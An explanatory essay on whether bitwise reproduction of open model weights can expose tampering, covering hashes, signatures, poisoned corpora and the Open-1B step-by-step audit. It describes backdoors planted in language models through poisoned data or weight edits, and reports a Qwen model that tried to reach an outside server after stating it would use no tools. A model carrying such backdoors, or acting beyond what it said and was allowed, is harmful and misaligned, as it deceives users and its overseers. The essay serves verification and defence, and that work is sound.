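# What bitwise reproduction of open model weights would and would not establish about safety

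## Weights, training data and what bit-for-bit reproduction means

Bitwise reproduction of an AI model means rerunning its published training run and obtaining weights identical to the developer's release, down to the last bit. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and they determine what it does. A large language model has billions of them, and nobody can tell how the model will behave by reading them. Reproduction doesn't require interpreting the weights, only checking whether the published ingredients produce the same ones again. Programmers do much the same when they rebuild a program from its source code to check the copy that users download. How useful a match is for judging safety depends on what the ingredients are and how strict the comparison is.

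### From a corpus to a file of numbers

A language model learns from a corpus, a large body of text. Software first turns the text into sequences of integers called tokens, each standing for a word or part of one. *Levanter*, by Hall, Zhou and Liang, describes the usual next step, in which the software combines short sequences and splits long ones until all have the same length. Ai2 (2025), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, published a corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens along with its Olmo 3 models.

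The weights start out as random numbers, and training improves them in steps. In one training step the software takes a batch of sequences, lets the model guess each token from the tokens before it, and measures how wrong the guesses were. It then works out, for every weight, which small change would have reduced the error, and makes that change. If *w*ₜ stands for the weights before step *t*, and *B*ₜ for the batch, then

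*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ + Δ(*w*ₜ, *B*ₜ)

where Δ is the correction. (Real training software also carries some running averages from step to step, which does not change the picture.) Each step takes the result of the one before as its starting point, and a long run has tens of thousands of steps or more. Along the way the developer saves checkpoints, copies of the training state at some step. A checkpoint in Levanter, the training framework that Hall and his co-authors built at Stanford, holds the weights, the running averages and the state of the random number generator, so that a run can stop and later continue as if nothing had happened.

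Developers train models in stages. Pretraining, the first and by far the largest, uses general text and produces a model that continues whatever passage it is given. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions, refuse some requests or use tools. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) covers a model with 16 billion weights and lists six stages: pretraining, two further rounds that adjust the data mixture and lengthen the passages the model can handle, and three kinds of post-training. In post-training, the model first imitates worked answers, then learns from pairs of answers in which one is better than the other, and finally receives rewards for good results. Each stage has its own data, and each stage after the first starts from the previous stage's weights, so an account of where the final weights came from has to include all six.

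### Training as a function

The whole process fits into one line:

*W* = *F*(*D*, *R*, *E*)

*W* is the final weights and *D* is the corpus. *R* is the recipe, meaning everything besides the corpus that fixes the run: the training code, the settings, the order of the data, the starting weights and the random seed, a number from which the software derives all its "random" choices. *E* is the underlying software and hardware, meaning the mathematical libraries, the compiler and the chips. *F* is the loop of steps described above, run to completion.

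The recipe can be much more than a settings file. Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford, says in its retrospective on its model with 32 billion weights that it started training, watched closely and made changes during the run. One change fixed an instability that had appeared around steps 70,000 to 80,000. Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) adds that the same run moved between several clusters of TPUs, Google's own AI chips, and changed architecture several times. For a run like that, *R* is a dated log of decisions, and *E* is a list of machines with the steps each one computed.

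To reproduce *W*, a second party takes the published *D* and *R*, runs *F* again and compares the result with the release. Both sides compute a hash of their weights file, which is a short fingerprint that two different files practically never share. For example, the download page for Marin's *Levanter* lists a 64-character hash, beginning 15d99e19, next to an archive of about 500 kilobytes, and anyone who downloads the archive can recompute the hash to check that the file arrived intact. A hash for a file of weights works the same way. If a single bit of a single weight differs, the new hash looks nothing like the old one, so the comparison shows whether the files are identical but not how similar they are.

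### Why a careful rerun can still miss

A yes is harder to get than it sounds, because of rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after nearly every operation, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Xie, Zhang and Chen (2025), in *RepDL*, give a short example in single precision, a common number format:

(0.5 + 10⁹) − 10⁹ = 0, whereas 0.5 + (10⁹ − 10⁹) = 0.5

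Near one billion, single precision can only hold multiples of 64, so adding a half to a billion gives a billion again, and subtracting a billion then leaves zero. If the two billions cancel first, the half remains. Training consists largely of long sums, which graphics chips (GPUs) compute by splitting the work over thousands of parallel lanes. The order in which GPUs combine the partial results varies between types of chip, and sometimes between runs on the same chip.

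Such tiny discrepancies tend not to cancel out, because each training step starts from the weights of the last. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) describes training as extremely sensitive to changes at the level of single bits. *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026) reports a set of small experiments, all with fixed seeds, in which reruns of one configuration still differed by up to about 0.02 nats (a nat is a unit of prediction error). That difference is small, but in some less stable configurations rounding could determine whether training stalled.

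The equation *W* = *F*(*D*, *R*, *E*) assumes that training is deterministic. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes determinism from reproducibility, which people often confuse. Determinism means that a computation returns the same result every time on the same machine with the same software, so that *F*(*D*, *R*, *E*) has one value. Reproducibility also requires that *F*(*D*, *R*, *E*₁) = *F*(*D*, *R*, *E*₂), bit for bit, where *E*₁ and *E*₂ are different environments, such as a cluster of GPUs and an ordinary processor. Training can be deterministic in both environments and still produce different weights in each.

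Usage of "reproducible" is not settled. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide for users of the company's chips, applies the word to runs that follow the same course given the same seed, settings, hardware and software. It treats "bitwise-deterministic" as a separate, stricter goal.

A third and much weaker sense is common in research papers, where reproducing a model means following its recipe and getting one that performs about as well. *open-sci-ref-0.01* (2025), which presents a family of small research models, compares one of them with a Hugging Face model of the same size, 1.7 billion weights. The paper's model averaged 0.549 on five standard tests after training on 300 billion tokens of a public web corpus. The Hugging Face model averaged 0.541 after training on 350 billion tokens of the same corpus with a separate training procedure. The similar scores are useful for choosing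 a training procedure, but they don't show whether someone secretly added a few documents to one of the runs.

### Tools for repeatable training

According to Hall et al., the Levanter training framework gives exactly the same course of training whenever the same code runs on the same hardware configuration, even if the run stops and restarts several times. To make this possible, Levanter logs the exact code version, the settings and the installed packages. Its current documentation limits the claim to TPUs and says that resuming a run on a different number of host machines breaks reproducibility for now.

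RepDL, a library from Microsoft Research, aims for the harder property, identical results on different devices. It rounds every basic operation in the one way that the international standard for computer arithmetic prescribes, and it performs every sum in a fixed order. The example in the library's public repository, *RepDL*, trains a small network to recognise handwritten digits and prints a hash of the trained weights. The hash, which begins 31ee86a7, is the same on different devices, so the example is a complete bitwise reproduction on a small scale. PyTorch, the most widely used training software, has its own deterministic setting, but even dividing by ten can still give different results on different devices when that setting is on.

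RepDL has considerable limits, though. It supports only single precision, while developers increasingly train in lower-precision formats whose arithmetic varies from chip to chip, and Microsoft offers the library for academic and non-production use. RepDL shows that different hardware can produce the same bits, but not that a model with billions of weights could be trained this way at an acceptable cost.

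### How much a developer discloses

Whether anyone can attempt a reproduction depends on what the developer has published. Outsiders can use closed models such as OpenAI's GPT Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus only as a service, and don't have *W*, *D* or *R*. Users of an open-weight model have *W*, but all or part of *D* or *R* stays private. Donaghy and colleagues put Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM in this group, which also includes OpenAI's gpt-oss models. When the gpt-oss models came out, Fortune (2025) reported that the training data and methods behind the company's most advanced models remained secret. A user of an open-weight model can compute the hash of the file, but doesn't have the complete inputs to *F*.

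Fully open models come with their weights, corpus and recipe. Olmo 3 is a current example. So far, outsiders can also replay the training of very few fully open models, recomputing recorded steps and comparing each result with a published hash. The example from 2026 is Open-1B, a small model from the company Gensyn.

Releases do not always fit neatly on such a ladder. The European Open Source AI Index rates weights, training data and training code separately, because a developer can share much of one and disclose nothing about another. The label "reproducible" also may not refer to bitwise reproduction. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of the documentation for 41 selected models, counts 27 as open-weight and 14 as "Open Source/Reproducible". The second group requires substantial access to the training code, together with data or information that would support reproduction by outsiders,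 but it does not require anyone to have obtained the same weights.

Fully open developers mostly promise materials. Interconnects' *Olmo 3* lists the full training data, the code, intermediate checkpoints, logs and a technical report. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a Swiss model family, states that outsiders can retrace every stage using what the project has released, and the Instella-MoE report presents its release as something to reproduce and audit. None of these promises includes identical weights. Donaghy and colleagues assert that OLMo, Apertus and Marin are not fully reproducible, because even someone who followed the recipe exactly would get slightly different numbers. They work for Gensyn, which built Open-1B, so they have an interest in defining full reproducibility this way.

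Other developers, however, acknowledge that retraining may not reproduce their own models' weights bit for bit. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) provides the public corpus and settings for retraining its language models but warns that the results are not bit-identical across devices. *TabOmics* (2026), which describes a model for biological data tables, publishes recipes and seeds but states that rerunning them will not reproduce the released weights. The original GPU runs were not set up to be deterministic. One source of randomness in the programming language was also not held fixed during several stages, so the recorded seeds alone cannot regenerate the artificial tables used to train the model.

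Kilaru and Hall (2025) claim in *Stanford’s Marin foundation model* that Marin-8B, a model with eight billion weights, is bit-for-bit reproducible even though its training moved between different TPU configurations. Their claim is about preemptions, when the cloud provider takes its machines back and the run has to resume later, so it is compatible with Donaghy and colleagues' objection, which concerns an outsider with other hardware. Given the caveat in Levanter's documentation, someone who wanted Marin-8B's exact bits would probably need the same kinds of TPU clusters, in the same order, with the switches at the same steps.

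### Poison, and the person with the file

The origin of weights matters partly because someone may have tampered with what the model learned. Poison is training data that a person has placed or altered to change what a model learns. Suppose a prankster fills some web pages with text that always puts the invented word "plomberry" just before a pancake recipe, and a developer's crawler collects those pages for a training corpus. The trained model might then answer every question normally unless a message contains "plomberry", in which case it explains how to make pancakes. The pages are the poison, the pancake habit is a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature), and "plomberry" is its trigger. In a malicious version, the trigger might instead make the model write, say, code with a security hole.

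Suppose an engineer at a clinic has downloaded an open model to summarise patients' letters. She has *W*, and she can use the published hash to confirm that it is the file the developer uploaded. If she tries the model on a few hundred old letters and the summaries are good, she has learned something about how it handles ordinary letters, but none of them will contain a word that only the prankster knows. She has neither the machines nor the time to rerun the training. If somebody else has rerun it and reports that the hashes match, she has to decide how much that report should reduce her worry.

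## What a matching hash proves and what it leaves open

For a reproduction to mean anything to the engineer at the clinic, three files have to agree: the one on her disk, the one the publisher released and the one the rerun produced. With *h* for the hash, she needs

*h*(her file) = *h*(release) = *h*(*F*(*D*, *R*, *E*))

Anyone who downloads the weights can check in a few minutes that their hash matches the published one, which shows that the copy is intact. To know whether retraining the model produces the same hash, they have to rely on whoever reran the training.

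### What follows from a match

If the right-hand equality holds, the weights follow from the declared code and data. Huynh and Hardouin explain in *Open Source Is Crucial for AI Transparency but Needs More Tooling* that a run with different code or data would practically never produce the same model, because there are so many possible models.

A matching hash implies that nobody edited the weights after training and that no data from outside the declared corpus shaped them, since one extra document would have altered a training step and, through it, all the later ones. Strictly speaking, the match shows only that the declared inputs alone produce exactly the released weights. The developer may have run a hundred private experiments before settling on the published corpus and recipe, and no rerun would reveal them.

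A match leaves open whether the corpus and recipe are harmless and whether the model behaves safely. Huynh and Hardouin say the model should behave properly if the data contain nothing malicious and the code has no backdoors. They set aside alignment, the problem of getting a model to pursue what its makers want. Somebody has to check those conditions, and even if they hold, the conclusion seems too strong.

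In a dispute from October 2026, Cohere, a Canadian AI developer and potential rival of Alibaba, reported that Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to send a short test string to a server in Beijing during a security test. The model had just written in its reasoning that it would use no external tools. According to The Indian Express' *Alibaba's AI model tried to 'secretly' reach China server*, outside researchers suspected an innocent cause. Alibaba had probably trained the model on thousands of practice tasks, and if those tasks routinely stored files on the company's own cloud servers, the model would have learned to save files there by default. If they are right, well-meant training data caused the behavior, and a bit-for-bit rerun of the training would reproduce it.

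A publisher's signature is a much cheaper check than a rerun. The publisher marks the file with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the key's holder marked exactly that file. The two checks catch different things:

| What went wrong | Does a signature expose it? | Does a reproduction expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone altered a copy after release | Yes, if the user checks it | Yes, if the user hashes her own copy |
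| The publisher edited the weights before release | No, the publisher signs the edited file | Yes |
| The publisher trained on undeclared data | No | Yes |
| The declared corpus contains poison | No | No, the rerun uses the same poison |
| The declared recipe is harmful | No | No |
| Someone tampered with the training software | No | Only if the rerun uses clean software |

The last row depends on the rerun's independence, since a compromised compiler that introduces the same fault in both runs leaves the hashes equal.

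### Signatures and edited weights

Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies that run open-weight models to "establish provenance before behavior". They want companies to use a signature to confirm that the file they received is the one the developer published, and to record a missing signature as an open risk. Behavioural tests cannot confirm this, because an altered copy may behave like the original in every test anyone thinks to run.

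In spring 2026 someone copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that removes personal details from text, and uploaded a malicious package under a similar name. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, though the attackers may have inflated the figure. If OpenAI had signed its package, users who checked the signature would have noticed the substitution. But the malware was in a script for loading the model, so someone who hashed only the weights and then ran the script would still have infected their computer.

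Signatures also fail when an attacker gains access to the publisher's own release system. In May 2026 a group called TeamPCP stole credentials from several software projects, including Mistral AI's, and published infected packages through the projects' own release systems. *Код червя Shai-Hulud опубликовали на GitHub* (2026), a report in the Russian security magazine Хакер, explains that the packages therefore carried valid signatures and certificates describing how the projects had built them, so they looked legitimate to developers.

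Editing a model's weights is not hard. In 2023 Mithril Security, the start-up behind Huynh and Hardouin's article, edited an open model to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. The company called it PoisonGPT and used it to show how an attacker could spread false information through a public model hub.

Several demonstrations in 2026 went further. Katie Paxton-Fear, a security researcher at Semgrep and Manchester Metropolitan University, fine-tuned an open-weight model, training it a little more on new examples. Digital Trends reports that ten poisoned examples were enough to make it reliably write code that lets attackers run commands on someone else's machine. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes how a researcher planted the same backdoor in five models with one small fine-tune each.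 The trigger was a concept rather than a fixed word, so there was no single string to search for.

A useful hash has to cover every weight in the release. In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) hid a backdoor in the part of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next that looks up stored values for short sequences of tokens. They changed 0.019% of the model's weights. The altered model complied with many harmful requests when the input contained the trigger, but almost never complied without it. Someone who verified only the main network would have found nothing wrong, because the attackers had not changed it.

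In all these cases an outsider altered a finished model, and a comparison with the developer's original file would expose the change. Fogel and colleagues supply a program that makes this comparison before loading the model. But a publisher could use the same methods before release and sign the result, leaving no clean original for comparison. Only reproducing the weights could expose that change, and outsiders cannot reproduce an open-weight model such as Qwen.

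### How far a match should move a belief

Some invented numbers help to show how much the engineer learns from a match. Suppose that before any rerun she gives a 2% chance to a hidden edit of the weights, a 1% chance to poison in the declared corpus and a 97% chance to neither. For simplicity, the two problems never occur together. Let *q* be the chance that a competent rerun gives the same hash when nobody has edited the weights. If somebody has edited them, the chance of a match is practically zero. Bayes' rule then gives

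P(poison | match) = (0.01 × *q*) / (0.02 × 0 + 0.01 × *q* + 0.97 × *q*) = 0.01 / 0.98 ≈ 1.02%

The value of *q* cancels out because poison in the corpus doesn't change the chance of a match. The probability of a hidden edit drops to zero, and its 2% is split between the other two possibilities in proportion to their earlier probabilities. Poison therefore becomes very slightly more likely, although the match is no evidence for it.

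Her total chance of a compromised model has fallen from 3% to about 1%. That gain comes entirely from the lower chance of a hidden edit, so its size depends on how likely she thought an edit was. If she had started with 0.1% for an edit and 1% for poison, the total would have fallen only from 1.1% to 1.0%. There is little data to settle these figures. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes that no public evidence shows deliberate poisoning of widely used open models, but stresses that nobody can reliably detect it. The 97% also includes models that behave badly for ordinary reasons, as Qwen may have done.

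The engineer has also seen only a report of a match. The tester might be dishonest, or might have hashed the wrong file. If she thinks that such a report would appear in 5% of cases even for edited weights, and in every case for unedited ones, the chance of an edit becomes

(0.02 × 0.05) / (0.02 × 0.05 + 0.98) ≈ 0.1%

That is still a large drop from 2%, and a second report from an independent tester would lower it further. But additional reports of a match, however many, provide no evidence about whether the training data was poisoned.

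A malicious publisher who expects outsiders to rerun the training has a reason to put the backdoor in the corpus instead of the weights. The engineer's 1% might then be too low for the models that are easiest to reproduce.

### When the hashes differ

Programmers have made this kind of comparison for years. Lamb and Zacchiroli (2021), in *Reproducible Builds*, attribute a mismatch either to a program that does not build identically every time or to tampering with a machine that built it. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) proposes a stricter rule, under which any mismatch raises an alarm and the archive that published the program is held responsible.

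Whether such a rule is fair depends on *q*. With the same starting figures as before, and a competent rerun that fails to match,

P(edit | mismatch) = 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × (1 − *q*))

For most fully open models, *q* is close to zero because of rounding, so the formula gives 2% and the engineer learns nothing from a mismatch. At *q* = 95%, the chance of an edit rises to 29%. (Lamb and Zacchiroli report that over 95% of the more than 30,000 packages in the development branch of Debian, a version of Linux, were reproducible in 2021.) At *q* = 99.9%, it is about 95%. A mismatch is serious evidence against a publisher only if reruns nearly always match when the publisher has been honest. Publishers who want a match to count in their favor have to accept that a mismatch would then count against them.

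Finding the cause of a mismatch is harder for models than for programs. Diffoscope, a tool from the Reproducible Builds project, unpacks two versions of a program and shows where they differ. Often the cause is trivial, such as a build date. Some software projects settle for what *Causes and Canonicalization of Unreproducible Builds in Java* (2025) calls accountable builds, in which developers explain and document the differences instead of removing them. That works because a programmer can see when a difference is only a date. In a model, a rounding difference spreads through billions of weights over thousands of training steps, and nobody can spot a small deliberate edit by eye among the resulting differences.

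One way around this is to accept weights that are close but not identical. Huynh and Hardouin describe a method in which the developer hands over a series of checkpoints and the verifier retrains short segments between them, checking that each ends near the next checkpoint. They concede that a tiny amount of extra training data might slip through. Donaghy and colleagues make the same objection to approximate checks and add that a few data points can be enough for a backdoor. Paxton-Fear's work suggests that ten examples can be enough, at least in fine-tuning.

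### Reproducible software and the xz backdoor

*Lila* (2026) describes the purpose of reproducible builds as a "verifiable link between source code and its compiled output". People can read the source, but the compiled program, or binary, is a file for machines. In December 2020, news broke that attackers had inserted malicious code into SolarWinds' Orion software during the build, and many US government offices were breached. Outsiders who could rebuild such a program from its source would notice that the official binary differed from theirs.

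Bitwise reproduction moves trust from the binary to the source but does not certify the source. Lamb and Zacchiroli acknowledge that users either audit the source code or, more likely, trust its developers.

A trusted developer planted the backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024) reconstruct the attack in *On the critical path to implant backdoors*. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to the project in 2021, did apparently useful work and gained the right to approve changes. In February 2024 he added the backdoor to the public source code, hidden in two files that looked like broken or oversized test data. A day later he released a new version with signed source archives he had prepared by hand. Those archives contained a script, missing from the public code, that extracted the backdoor during the build.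 On an affected server, anyone holding a particular secret key could then run commands without logging in.

A rebuild could have exposed only part of this. If a tester had started from Jia Tan's signed archive, the script would have run again and produced the same backdoored program. Lins and colleagues say that reproducibility "does not help" when the build starts from a compromised archive. If the tester had started from the public code, which lacked the script, the backdoor would have stayed inside its test files and the result would have differed from the program that Linux distributions were shipping. That difference could have exposed the privately added script, but not the test files, which anyone could already download, or the two years of patient work that earned Jia Tan his position. If he had also put the script in the public code, the rebuild would have matched.

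The hidden script was a weak point, but Jia Tan presumably accepted it because a public script might have attracted attention. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) similarly says that he used the test files because a direct change to the program's code would have been obvious. He hid the payload in test data because programmers seldom read it.

If the publisher sends the tester a private bundle of training data, a match shows only that training on that bundle produces the weights. Anyone who reruns a model's training should therefore download the corpus from the place where everyone else can inspect it. Using another source is an easy mistake to make. Lins and colleagues looked at 61 Debian packages that popular internet servers depend on and found that only ten drew directly on the automatically generated archive of the public code.

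### A source too long to read

Like Jia Tan's test files, and unlike source code, a model's corpus can't practically be inspected by reading it. A corpus of 400 billion tokens is small by current standards. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need 20 million hours to read it, or about ten thousand years of full-time work. Ai2's corpus for Olmo 3 is nearly fifteen times as long. Software can search such a corpus, but only for things that somebody has thought to look for, which is a much weaker form of inspection than reading.

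Besides being long, the corpus is harder to interpret than source code. A competent programmer can usually work out what a line of code does, but nobody can work out from a web page how it will change a model. The prankster's pages about pancakes look like slightly odd cookery writing, and they do their damage in combination, over many training steps. Moving trust from the weights to the corpus helps because people can at least search the corpus, but it helps much less than the corresponding move in software.

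The case for reproduction looks better, though, when we compare what an attacker has to do with and without it. A publisher who wants a backdoor in an ordinary open-weight model can add it privately after training, for perhaps $100, and outsiders will have nothing to compare the weights with. If outsiders can reproduce the model, the publisher has to put the backdoor into a corpus that anyone can download or a recipe that anyone can read. It stays there, under the publisher's name, for as long as people keep copies, so someone who learns to recognise a new kind of poison in 2028 can search the corpora of 2026 for it. A publisher whose corpus turns out to contain planted text also cannot claim that a hacker swapped the weights.

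An honest publisher benefits from the same record. Alibaba's defenders had to guess how the company trained Qwen. If Alibaba had made the training run reproducible and published its practice tasks, they could have searched those tasks for the Beijing servers and perhaps ended the argument within a day.

Huynh and Hardouin describe the benefit as accountability after the fact, which becomes protection beforehand only if people keep reviewing the code and data. Publishers are also easier to hold accountable than outsiders. "Jia Tan" was presumably a pseudonym, and a prankster who poisons public web pages can be just as anonymous, while the publisher can truthfully say it didn't know about the poisoning.

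Someone also has to rerun the training. *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) argues that reproducible builds bring users no benefit until independent testers rebuild the software and app stores or similar services act on the results. Very few such testers exist, even for ordinary programs. Retraining a model costs far more than rebuilding a program. Huynh and Hardouin cite an estimate of $5 million for Llama 65B, an older model from Meta.

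### Two claims for verifiable training

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, built AICert with Mithril Security to avoid the expense of a second training run. A security chip in the training server records hashes of the server's software, the training code, the data and the resulting weights, and binds them together in a certificate. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) argues that such certificates would let regulators check a developer's account of its training. However, users would have to trust the chip and the server around it.

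Aguirre and Millet also write that a verifier could attest that the fine-tuning "did not introduce any backdoors", but later in the article they acknowledge that the project has yet to address the detection of poisoned models and datasets. The two statements are compatible only if "backdoors" means those introduced through undeclared data or tampering. AICert would issue a valid certificate for fine-tuning on a poisoned dataset if the developer declared it. The prototype also covers only fine-tuning, so it could not rule out a backdoor already present in the starting model. No third party had audited the prototype when the article appeared.

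Gensyn's claims for Open-1B are more careful in one respect. Donaghy and colleagues say that bitwise verification guarantees that the model was trained exactly as declared, which is right if the audit covers every step and the software is sound. They also say that it does not remove biases, but they go too far when they add that an auditor can be "absolutely certain which biases may be present". After a complete audit, the auditor knows every document that could have biased the model, but not which of them did, in which direction or by how much. Elsewhere in the paper, Donaghy and colleagues observe that some preference biases are difficult or even impossible to detect until someone analyses the particular subject. They make that point about open-weight models with undisclosed data, but someone still has to do the analysis when the data is public.

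## Replaying a published training run: the Open-1B audit

Gensyn released Open-1B in September 2026 so that outsiders without a GPU cluster could check how the company had trained it. Because Gensyn published a hash for every training step, volunteers can each replay a few steps on their own machines. If together they replay every step, they check as much as one complete rerun would.

### The run and its corpus

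Open-1B has 1.61 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Donaghy and colleagues trained it on 400 billion tokens using six machines, each with eight Nvidia H100 data-centre GPUs. The run had 80,957 steps. Most steps used about 4.7 million tokens, but steps were smaller for the first 4 billion tokens and used 9.4 million tokens each for the last 40 billion. The computing took 27.8 days, spread over 29.5 days because engineering problems broke the run into seven segments. After each break, the team went back to the latest checkpoint, repeated some steps and compared the new hashes with the old ones. This was a useful first test of determinism, but it did not test reproducibility on other hardware because the team repeated the steps on the same cluster.

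The corpus combines four public collections:

| Collection | Kind of text | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline | Web pages | 240.0 million | 300.5 billion |
| FineWeb-Edu | Educational web pages | 59.5 million | 59.8 billion |
| The Stack v2 | Program code | 27.4 million | 54.2 billion |
| Proof-Pile-2 | Science and mathematics | 5.3 million | 36.0 billion |
| Total | | 332.2 million | 450.5 billion |

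Gensyn relied mostly on the filters that the four projects had already applied, which remove duplicates and low-quality pages. It added three filters, none of them meant to find poison. It kept FineWeb-Edu pages that an automatic grader had scored 3 or higher for educational value (about a quarter of them), limited the code to permissively licensed files of at most one megabyte, and dropped empty documents. Gensyn also left in near-duplicates that appear in both web collections, so the prankster's pancake pages could have entered the corpus twice.

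Training stopped after 89% of the corpus and used no document more than once. Because the document order is fixed, an auditor can work out which documents training never used and at which step it used each of the others.

### Recomputing a single step

Suppose an auditor wants to check the training step that follows the checkpoint at step 40,000. She downloads the checkpoint, which holds the weights and two running averages for each weight. In the number formats that Donaghy and colleagues list, this takes ten bytes per weight, or about 16 gigabytes in total (this and later estimates without a source are simple arithmetic). She hashes this state and confirms that the result matches the published hash.

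Next the auditor needs the batch. She can rebuild it from the corpus, its file lists and the training seed, which is 42, so she doesn't have to accept one from Gensyn. One random number generator chooses which collection supplies the next document. Others shuffle the files within each collection and the documents within each file. The software joins the chosen documents end to end, with a separator after each, and cuts the result into windows of 4,097 tokens. A small record of the position in this stream lets her start at step 40,000 without going through all the earlier documents.

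She then runs the model on the batch and computes the gradients, the numbers that show how a small change in each weight would affect the error. The software uses them to update the running averages and the weights, and she hashes the new state. If *S*ₜ is the state before the step, *B*ₜ the batch and *G* the computation of one step, she has checked that

*h*(*S*ₜ) = *h*ₜ and *h*(*G*(*S*ₜ, *B*ₜ)) = *h*ₜ₊₁

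where *h*ₜ and *h*ₜ₊₁ stand for the published hashes. (The real hashes also cover the batches and the gradients.) The two equations are one link in a chain. The chain begins with starting weights that anyone can generate from the seed, and it ends with the released model.

The auditor must also follow a few exceptions in the recipe. Twice, at steps 1,782 and 43,737, the training software skipped five updates in a row because the gradients were unusually large. The rule for skipping is fixed in advance, so a replay that applies it should skip the same updates.

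### One machine in place of forty-eight

During training, each of the 48 GPUs processed its share of a batch in portions of four windows, with six portions per main-phase step. A single device can do the same work by processing all 288 portions of a step one after another. This takes much longer, but the device needs to hold only one copy of the model and a few running totals.

The difficulty is to add up the results in the order the cluster used, since a different order means different rounding. Standard communication software for GPUs chooses its own order depending on the layout of the cluster. Donaghy and colleagues found that adding the same numbers on a single device came within roughly 10⁻¹¹ of the cluster's result, in relative terms, but did not give the same bits. They therefore replaced that part of the software. Within each machine, the new version adds the results of the eight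 GPUs in ascending order. Between machines it works in pairs, so for six machines the sum is

((*g*₁ + *g*₂) + (*g*₃ + *g*₄)) + (*g*₅ + *g*₆)

where *g*₁ is the gradient from the first machine, and so on. The audit program follows the same brackets and moves partial sums to disk while it waits for the rest.

The arithmetic inside each GPU must also be reproducible, so Gensyn wrote RepOps, a library of basic operations that return identical bits on Nvidia GPUs, Apple GPUs and ordinary processors. Like Microsoft's RepDL, it performs every sum in a fixed order. It also removes several smaller differences between chips. Some chips compute *a* × *b* + *c* with one rounding and others with two, so RepOps always uses two. Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as exactly zero, so RepOps makes all other devices do the same. Ordinary processors divide by a number where Nvidia GPUs multiply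 by its reciprocal, which can change the last digit, so Gensyn's code always multiplies when it takes an average. Random numbers come from a formula that depends only on the seed and the position in the sequence, because different chips' built-in generators give different numbers even with the same seed.

Open-1B applies the approach to the full pretraining of a language model with more than a billion weights, a much larger case than RepDL's example. Most of the heavy arithmetic is done in 8-bit integers.

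Without such measures, even the original developer can fail to get the same weights twice. Ai2 retrained the first 37,000 steps of its OLMo 2 1B, a model of similar size, from the original starting weights to save more checkpoints. Ai2 warns on the download page, *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, that the new checkpoints are not identical to the original run because training is not deterministic. Ai2 had the code, the data and the starting weights, so an outsider could hardly expect to do better.

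### Getting the state between two checkpoints

Gensyn published a hash for every step but a checkpoint only every 100 steps. An auditor can use a hash to confirm a state she already has, but she can't reconstruct the state from it. To check step 40,051, she needs the 16-gigabyte state from just before that step. Donaghy and colleagues say the audit program can replay any step but don't explain where that state comes from.

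The auditor could load checkpoint 40,000 and replay every step through the one in question. For a step chosen at random, that means replaying about 50 steps on average. Gensyn could instead have stored the state at every step, but that would have taken about 1.3 million gigabytes. It could also recompute single states on request. The auditor wouldn't have to trust any state it sent, because she could check its hash first.

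Unless Gensyn supplies the missing states, the practical unit of an audit is the 100 steps between one checkpoint and the next. The run has about 810 of these intervals. An auditor who replays one has a hundred chances to notice a mismatch and ends with a state to compare with the next checkpoint.

### What reproducibility cost

On a single machine with eight H100s, ordinary PyTorch trained the same architecture 6.8 times as fast as Gensyn's reproducible software. On six machines the ratio fell to 5.2, mainly because the ordinary version spent a larger share of its time communicating over a slow network. Donaghy and colleagues describe the slowdown as about fivefold, but their comparison leaves out hashing, which added about six seconds to each step. With hashing included, the ratio on six machines is about 6.7, based on their measurements. They expect to eliminate nearly all of the added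 time by moving the hashing onto the GPUs.

They limited the slowdown by training in 8-bit integers. In the more common 16-bit format, reproducible training was 12.2 times slower than ordinary PyTorch on one machine. But the 8-bit model had a higher prediction error than a model with the same architecture that the team trained in 16 bits with ordinary PyTorch, on the same data in the same order. The gap grew during training and was about 0.2 nats at the end.

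Open-1B also scores lower than OLMo 2 1B, averaging 25.4 against 31.9 on the benchmarks Gensyn reports. The gap is widest on some tests of everyday knowledge and common sense. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage, Open-1B gets 48.6 and OLMo 2 1B gets 67.5. Open-1B is ahead on a set of hard school science questions, 36.2 to 26.1. On MMLU, a large exam with four answer choices per question, both score close to the 25% that guessing would give.

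We can't isolate the effect of reproducible arithmetic from these scores, because OLMo 2 1B had ten times as much training data. Donaghy and colleagues say they trained on fewer tokens partly because of the slowdown, so reproducibility did indirectly lower their model's quality. The engineer at the clinic probably wouldn't choose either model to summarise letters.

The same measurements give an estimate of what an audit would cost. Gensyn's eight-GPU machine processed 42,100 tokens a second without hashing, or about 5,260 per GPU. At that speed, one H100 would need about 15 minutes for a main-phase step and 30 minutes for one of the larger steps at the end. The whole run would take about 880 GPU-days, two thirds of what the original training used. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour per H100, that comes to about $63,000. These estimates are based on training speed, and nobody has published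 a timed replay to compare them with. A gaming card or laptop would be slower, perhaps much slower.

A company or a public agency could afford $63,000. A volunteer with one suitable GPU could replay 100 consecutive main-phase steps in about 25 hours.

### How much a partial audit can find

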